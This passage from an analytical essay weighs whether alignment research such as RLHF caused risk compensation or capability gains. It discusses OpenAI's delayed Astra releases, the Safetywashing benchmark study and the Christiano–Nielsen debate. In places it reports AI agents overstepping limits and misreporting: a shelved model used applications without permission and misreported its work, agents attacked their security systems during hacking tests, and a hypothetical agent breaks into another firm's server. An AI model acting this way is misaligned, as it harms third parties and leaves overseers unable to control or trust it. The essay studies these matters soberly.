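The commenter who saw little sign of meaningful restraint in 2024 would have to revise that view, at least for OpenAI. The company stopped training runs it wanted to continue, delayed a flagship release and sold a model with some of its most valuable functions switched off for most customers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. Trammell had thought there was a good chance of such a change.

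The delays were short, however. OpenAI had planned to release a new Astra in October and released one on 17 November, two to seven weeks late. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI briefly paused training its most capable systems and had only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access.

If concern about safety is delaying OpenAI's models by only a month or two, even a perfect safeguard could bring more capable models forward by only that much, which limits risk compensation in capability. But only a few testers could use Astra's strongest cyber functions at first, and many more people would probably like to. A much better way to detect attackers could lead OpenAI to open these functions to far more users, so compensation may be larger in access and autonomy than in capability.

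There is less evidence about other companies, and it is mixed. Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release broadly. But two months earlier, according to Axios, it had rolled back its commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. A company may be willing to hold back one model it considers dangerous but unwilling to promise to hold back others while its rivals continue.

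OpenAI slowed down in 2026 because its models could break into well-protected systems. The first version of ChatGPT could not do this, so the events of 2026 also do not show that developers were holding back when RLHF arrived. The 2024 view may have been right about the developers of its time.

### Staying within scope

OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the decision that looks like the strongest evidence of restraint. It had planned to release the model, but explained, in words quoted by Bloomberg, that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", which means doing what the user has asked for and permitted, and no more. An agent that exceeds its permissions can do serious damage, and customers pay for agents that stay within them.

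OpenAI treats staying within authorised scope as both a safety property and a product feature. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists this among the ways the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the model as the smartest and most aligned in the world. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that people have to be able to trust models more when the models do more by themselves. She said OpenAI had therefore taken care to teach Astra to stay within what the user intended.

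OpenAI may have shelved the release because it thought GPT-6.1 Astra was too dangerous, in which case it showed restraint. Or it may have thought customers would be unhappy with an agent that misreported its work and used applications without permission. Holding back a model with these faults protects sales as well as users. The faults were especially bad for business because GPT-6.1 Astra's main selling point was supposed to be unsupervised work.

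The same problem affects any growth that follows an improvement. If an agent stays within scope more reliably, its developer may let it run for longer because accidents have become rarer, and customers may leave it alone for longer because it does better work. Like the politeness that RLHF gave chatbots, this reliability improves both safety and the product, so any later increase in autonomy would be as hard to interpret as ChatGPT's growth.

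A developer that cared only about sales would have a strong reason to prevent failures that hurt its customers, and a weaker one, mainly the fear of lawsuits and scandal, to prevent failures that hurt other people. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair some software by the evening. If the agent deletes the company's files, the company will complain. If the agent breaks into another firm's server to get a missing password, the company may get its repair on time and never find out about the break-in.

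OpenAI has tested for failures of the second kind. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks, as its agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. With the usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. If OpenAI published results like these for models it shelved as well as those it released, outsiders could see whether danger to third parties affects its release decisions.

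The limits on cyber functions are already a clearer case than the shelved release. Ordinary quality control can't easily explain them, because security researchers want these functions and restricting them makes the product worse for honest users. If OpenAI gets better at telling defenders from attackers and then widens access without changing the price or the model, demand will also be a poor explanation for the change in access.

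## Does the product value of RLHF count against alignment research?

Critics who say that alignment research has made AI more dangerous usually cite RLHF, and they often treat two separate charges as one. The first is risk compensation, in which developers saw that their models had become safer and so built or released more than they otherwise would have. The second is that RLHF had a capabilities externality, a side effect of safety research that makes AI systems more capable or speeds up their development. RLHF could have done this directly, by making models better at their tasks, or indirectly, by earning money that companies then spent on stronger models.

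Risk compensation requires somebody to believe that the risk has fallen, whereas a capabilities externality would occur even if no developer had ever thought about risk.

### Counting the same growth twice

In the running example, harmful replies fell by 200, from 1,000 to 800. The expected gain was 600 fewer harmful replies, and the extra million conversations added back 400. A critic who subtracts 400 because people took more risk, and another 400 because RLHF made the product popular, counts the harm from the same conversations twice and wrongly concludes that harmful replies rose by 200.

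The critic should divide the 400 replies between the two charges, as in the earlier split of 100 from lower perceived risk and 300 from better answers.

Harm that comes through revenue is harder to classify. Revenue from the extra conversations may pay for a stronger model, which does harm beyond the 400 replies. How to classify that harm depends on what caused the growth that earned the revenue. It is a further result of compensation if the company opened its assistant to the public only because the assistant had become safer, and part of the externality if customers came for the better answers.

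The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A limit on deployment can stop developers from offsetting a safety gain by taking more risk. In Trammell's model, more safety work made survival more likely when the laboratory could not raise its capability or deployment in response. Choosing a different research topic would not have the same effect, because even a filter against biological weapons, which adds nothing to a model's capability, may persuade a developer to release a stronger model.

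The usual remedy for externalities is to choose research that has fewer of them. This applies differential technological development, which the scientist Michael Nielsen describes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) as holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that improve safety. He traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Limits on deployment are less useful here because once researchers publish a technique, any developer can use it to build stronger systems, including ones the developer never releases.

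### Reduced concern as a side effect

Researchers sometimes list risk compensation under capabilities. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) look for patterns of activity inside a language model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and use them to monitor the model or change its behaviour. Their appendix contains a completed checklist for safety papers, based on one that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Under "Safety-Capabilities Balance", researchers must name a way their work could hasten general capabilities or existential risks.

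Zou and colleagues answer that people may worry less about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. This could encourage companies or countries "to race more intensely". All of the harm in this answer would come from people's response to lower perceived risk, not from a more capable model. In the preceding item, the researchers explain that their method leaves the underlying model fixed and only nudges its behaviour. The harm would be risk compensation if the method had made deception less likely. If people only thought it had, racing would add to the danger with no safety gain to offset it.

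A researcher who chose topics only by how little they affect capability would approve of representation engineering and overlook the one danger that Zou and colleagues name in that answer.

RLHF would do worse on other parts of the checklist. One item lists goals that usually count as capabilities research, including helpfulness, informativeness and executing clear instructions, and InstructGPT's raters rewarded all three. But an earlier item, on competitive pressure, treats giving up a lot of capability or economic value as a weakness. RLHF helps sales and reduces performance only slightly, so its product value counts in its favour on that item.

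Both judgments are reasonable. If a safety technique makes a product worse, cautious developers may adopt it while reckless ones refuse and pull ahead. RLHF improves the product, and companies adopted it without a law requiring them to.

### Improving safety more than capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that when research affects both safety and general capability, it should improve the balance between them, which means improving safety by more than ordinary progress in capability would have done anyway. More cautious researchers can aim to leave general capability unchanged. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that a more capable system may avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage or be more useful to someone with bad intentions. A gain on a safety test that comes with a gain in general capability might therefore leave the world no safer.

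They illustrate the rule with anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image classifiers also tend to detect anomalies better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 10-point gain in accuracy usually comes with a 5-point gain in detection. A method that produces exactly those gains is ordinary progress. A method that adds 10 points of accuracy and 12 of detection beats the trend by 7 points, and so does one that adds 7 points of detection and no accuracy. Both satisfy the rule, but only the second satisfies the more cautious version, because it leaves accuracy unchanged.

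To apply the rule, researchers measure how a method changes scores on a safety test and on tests of general capability. RLHF's direct externality looks small on standard capability tests, since it did little or nothing to improve most scores. But people much preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, so the externality was large if doing what people ask counts as a general capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika count RLHF's product value against it. They cite training language models on people's preferences as an example of a safety goal with predictable side effects on capability, since "users prefer smarter models". They suggest modelling more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of people's preferences about tasks. Following this advice would have ruled out much of InstructGPT's training data, which came from ordinary tasks, but might have allowed the separate comparisons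 for harm that Bai and colleagues collected.

The rule is about what a technique does to a model, so it can't protect against risk compensation. A filter that didn't change the model's capabilities would meet even the more cautious version of the rule, but total harm could rise if the developer responded by greatly expanding the model's use.

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed the objection that safety work could create a false perception of safety and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They answered that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, and that the field should guard against a false sense of security in future. This answer is thin because it gives no way to detect the problem and barely addresses companies with serious safety teams, whose leaders have more reason to feel reassured.

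### The Safetywashing method

Measuring capability and safety separately only works if the safety tests measure something other than capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for dozens of standard benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.

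They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Each model's weighted total is its capability score. This score accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models. A small Qwen model scored −7.56, while the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. When no models tie, this is

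correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics scores of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. They treat any correlation under 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe.

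| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation, as judged by AI models (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| People's votes between two models' answers (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% |
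| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench are the benchmarks closest to RLHF, since Chatbot Arena records people's preferences directly and MT-Bench uses AI judges meant to match them. Scores on both correlate with capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks do with each other. They correlate about as strongly with training compute, so a developer could probably raise its scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues conclude that a company can improve on such measures without making anything safer. Around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem.

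Sycophancy got worse as capability rose, and the correlation was almost the same (−65.6%) among base models, which have had no chat training. RLHF therefore can't be the whole explanation, though what happened with GPT-4o is a reason to suspect preference training plays a part.

The method is limited because a correlation across models describes a benchmark and can't show what any particular technique causes. Larger models may win more votes in Chatbot Arena because they know more, but that doesn't mean RLHF wins votes by adding knowledge. InstructGPT is a counterexample, because people preferred a small version of it to a far larger GPT-3.

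Zou and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points by adjusting its internal activity. They did not retrain the model, so the adjustment probably made better use of information the model already contained. Anyone who relied on TruthfulQA's 81.2% correlation with capability might still dismiss the improvement as a gain in capability.

Ren and colleagues recognise this difference when they discuss the Brier score, which combines a model's accuracy with how well its confidence matches its accuracy. They find the score highly misleading for comparing different models, because it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, but accept that it may work for comparing techniques on a single model. They still prefer benchmarks designed to remove the effect of capability, because researchers tend to stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular. This is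 a good reason to design better benchmarks, but the correlations are still not estimates of RLHF's effect.

A low correlation also doesn't show that a technique won't speed up capabilities. Better resistance to jailbreaks could make companies more willing to buy a model, and the revenue could pay for a more capable one. Benchmark scores for the two models wouldn't show this effect. Nor would they measure ChatGPT's effect on investment, since the money went into later models, many of them built by other companies.

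### When safety funding leaks into capability

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, models how large a side effect on capability is tolerable in safety research. An intermediary arranges for rival AI developers to share resources, charges them for the harm caused by the resulting speed-up, and spends the money on alignment research. Some of this money leaks, meaning it pays for research that advances capability instead of safety. The plan succeeds if safety reaches a target before the leading developer becomes capable enough to deploy.

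Let F be the flow of funding and ρ the share that leaks. In the simpler version of the model, starting with no safety progress, the two times are

time for safety = L / (τα(1 − ρ)F)

time for capability = Γ / (μ₀ + κρF)

L measures how much safety is still needed, and Γ how far capability has to grow. Capability would grow at the rate μ₀ without the funding. The constants α and κ are the effects of a unit of money on safety and capability, and τ is how long developers do safety research before they deploy. Safety arrives first if

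F[τΓα(1 − ρ) − Lκρ] > Lμ₀

If the expression in square brackets is zero or negative, no amount of funding is enough. It reaches zero at the critical leakage threshold,

ρ = τΓα / (τΓα + Lκ)

With the invented values τ = α = κ = 1, Γ = 2, L = 3 and μ₀ = 0.1, the threshold is 40%.

| Share of funding that leaks | Funding must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.60 |
| 40% or more | No amount is enough |

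More money can make up for leakage below the threshold, but at or above it, only reducing the leakage helps. The threshold is higher when capability has further to grow, so a research programme that does little damage early on could become harmful if it continued until dangerous systems were close.

In a stricter version of the model, safety builds up gradually, and even slight leakage eventually makes extra funding backfire. With the same invented figures, 20% leakage and a funding level of 10, safety reaches its target in 0.87 units of time, just ahead of capability at 0.95. Doubling the funding shortens safety's time to 0.61 and capability's to 0.49, so capability arrives first.

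The model also contains something like risk compensation. The race leads a developer to deploy once its system reaches a certain value, which is inversely proportional to the chance that deployment will be safe. If this chance rises from 50% to 80%, the required value falls by 37.5%, so the developer can deploy earlier. Even research with no leakage could have this effect.

Kapelko proposes measuring leakage with the correlations from Ren and colleagues, but a correlation is not a share of spending. Chatbot Arena's 62.1% doesn't mean 62.1% of the money spent on RLHF went into capability, and the figure for sycophancy is negative, which a share can't be. The threshold is useful because it shows that leakage can matter more than the size of the budget. But nobody has measured RLHF's leakage, so we can't tell whether it was above or below the threshold.

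### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defends his work mainly against the externality charge. He argues partly that the work was replaceable, because RLHF's growing value to companies makes it more certain that someone else would have developed it. He adds that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so the progress they cause by accident should usually be a small part of the total.

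In a footnote written long after the post, he made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10. Nobody can check this estimate, and he has an obvious interest in a low one, although he also wrote that in some sense it was a big acceleration.

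Christiano also argues that delay creates an overhang. If developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, then invested faster once they realized their mistake. He would rather the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because low spending leaves more room for a sudden increase. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

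This argument requires that investment later catches up and that late safety research is more useful than early research. Suppose avoiding RLHF slows early progress by 10 weeks, but catch-up investment later removes 7 weeks from the period just before dangerous systems arrive. If safety researchers achieve as much in an early week as in a late one, the delay gives them 3 extra weeks. If a late week is worth two early ones, they gain 10 early weeks but lose the equivalent of 14 early weeks, so the delay makes things worse.

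Christiano also argues that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can work on harder problems. Few people will try to fix the flaws of a method that nobody has built, especially if existing models have simpler flaws that the method would remove. Building the method also tests predictions about how it will fail. RLHF shares much of its machinery with more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge. Christiano thinks a safety community that avoided anything useful would end up with too little engineering experience to put its own ideas into practice.

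Hendrycks and Mazeika reject a similar argument. They think safety researchers have plenty of other problems to work on, and can leave capability advances to the rest of the field and study the results afterwards. This is good advice if someone else is about to build what the safety researchers need. But Christiano found most researchers sceptical of RLHF before 2017, so safety researchers might have had to wait years for someone else to develop it.

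Christiano compares avoiding RLHF with lobbying against a simpler tax code in the hope that painful taxes turn the public against new ones. Such lobbying might keep taxes down, but it would probably be a bad way to reduce the harm taxes do. It seems unwise to him, for similar reasons, to make AI worse at what people want so that they want less of it. He adds that RLHF does not appear to increase the capabilities most directly relevant to risk, and speeds up AI only by making it more useful.

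The comparison is most convincing to people who mainly dislike how AI behaves, and less so to people who fear more powerful AI in itself. Someone who expected the next tax to ruin the country might think a painful tax code was worth keeping.

The whole defence also assumes that RLHF leads towards methods that will work on powerful systems. Christiano accepts that if training on human evaluations can't be made to work, most of the benefits aren't real, which would be a powerful argument against RLHF. Some commenters on his post argued that RLHF makes models less safe than plain text prediction does, because it changes how they represent the world in ways that are hard to predict. Christiano answered that imitation training also causes almost all of the changes they described, and asked for a clearer argument or direct evidence that such changes could lead to catastrophe.

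### Can the research be both important and replaceable?

Habryka objected that supporters of RLHF research had not relied on replaceability in earlier conversations. He remembered them saying that their work made a real difference and might well not happen without them. If other people would have developed RLHF anyway, its inventors can't take credit for the benefits while disowning the harms. Another commenter argued that the work either had no net effect, because someone else would have done it, or did harm, because nobody else would have.

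Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF, and that the benefit came from doing it sooner. His team worked on it before it mattered commercially, which let safety researchers start on the next problem. Companies would have developed it later, once they needed it.

So the same research can be important for safety and replaceable for business, depending on the timing. Suppose safety researchers develop a technique in 2018 that has no commercial value until 2022. If companies would otherwise have developed it in 2022, safety researchers have it four years earlier and products arrive no sooner. If companies would have taken until 2024, safety researchers have it six years earlier, but products also arrive two years earlier. The dilemma depends on classifying work as either replaceable or not, without considering how long the replacement would take.

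Habryka and Christiano disagreed about how many months away a replacement for RLHF was when ChatGPT came out. Each additional month adds a month to the externality.

The head start may also have been less useful than Christiano hoped. He had expected methods such as debate to start producing interesting results with fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He found this the most compelling argument against the importance of his work, because researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods that suit smaller models. He also thought that the best case that safety-minded people had done harm was based on their helping to train language models in the first place, rather than on RLHF.

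### Nielsen on practical alignment work

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, objects more broadly that practical alignment work is "extremely accelerationist". He thinks newspapers would still barely mention AI if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot notorious for its offensive posts. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. Without those systems, he argues, bombs would go off at random, so nobody would build them and there would be no nuclear threat. He admires Christiano's willingness to examine his own work, but thinks Christiano is "only partially facing up" to how much it would hasten dangerous AI.

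The nuclear comparison is an example of risk compensation. A control system makes accidents less likely without making a bomb more powerful, and governments respond by building more bombs. But Nielsen also says that alignment work makes AI more attractive to customers and more profitable for investors, which is partly an externality. An arms treaty could limit the number of bombs, but asking engineers to design control systems with fewer side effects would not help, because the control itself makes the bombs usable.

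His claim about alignment work as a whole could be true even if RLHF mattered little. Some method had to stop ChatGPT from behaving like Tay, but Christiano thinks it didn't have to be RLHF. Someone who worked on RLHF is responsible only for the difference between RLHF and the next best method, unless that method also came from alignment research.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, restates the objection and argues that the main danger is that superintelligent AI would give people great power and make dangerous technologies easier to develop. His argument does not depend on AI escaping human control. This makes obedience more worrying, because a model that reliably follows instructions will also follow those of someone who wants a weapon. The argument therefore challenges Christiano's view that RLHF did not add the kind of capability that matters for risk. A model with dangerous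 knowledge is more useful to an attacker if it understands what the attacker wants, although training it to refuse can remove some of this advantage.

In his later footnote, partly a response to Nielsen, Christiano wrote that bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week was not a major harm and might even be a benefit, since few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018 and losing a week then meant losing little of that work. The public attention that Nielsen blames for attracting investment could also have drawn people into safety work and made governments take the risks seriously.

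Nielsen sees a dilemma in practical alignment work, because humanity may have no chance of building safe systems without it, but it also brings dangerous systems closer. He doesn't conclude that people should stop doing it. How bad the dilemma is depends on how much each kind of alignment research helps make systems safe and how much it speeds up dangerous ones, and he doesn't estimate either in his argument.

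### What depends on facts and what on values

Much of this dispute is about facts, such as how soon someone else would have developed RLHF, whether investment catches up after a delay, how much more researchers learn about safety from nearly dangerous systems than from weaker ones, and whether training on human judgments can work for nearly dangerous systems. No one can rerun history, but evidence could narrow the disagreement. For example, researchers could train the same base model with careful imitation and with RLHF, then see which version people would use.

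Even if people agreed on the facts, they would have to decide how much a delay is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that each week AGI arrives earlier adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Four weeks, the low end of the range implied by Habryka's estimates, would add 0.04 points, while four days, in line with Christiano's guess, would add about 0.006. RLHF research reduced the risk overall if its safety benefits were larger than these increases. But someone who cares most about people alive today might accept a small increase in risk in exchange for earlier medical advances, a trade that someone who cares most about the long-term future might reject.

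The tax comparison also depends partly on values. Two people could agree that withholding RLHF would delay dangerous AI by a month and still disagree about whether that justifies keeping a useful product from the public. Facts alone also cannot settle whether obedient AI is good, because people disagree about who should have the power it would provide.

These arguments about product value don't automatically apply to the rest of alignment research. Tice and colleagues made a model safer without making it a better product by adding synthetic documents to its training text. A technique like that gives customers little reason to buy and competitors little to copy, so the externality objection hardly applies. Developers could still respond by releasing a stronger model, and researchers could not prevent that by choosing a different topic.
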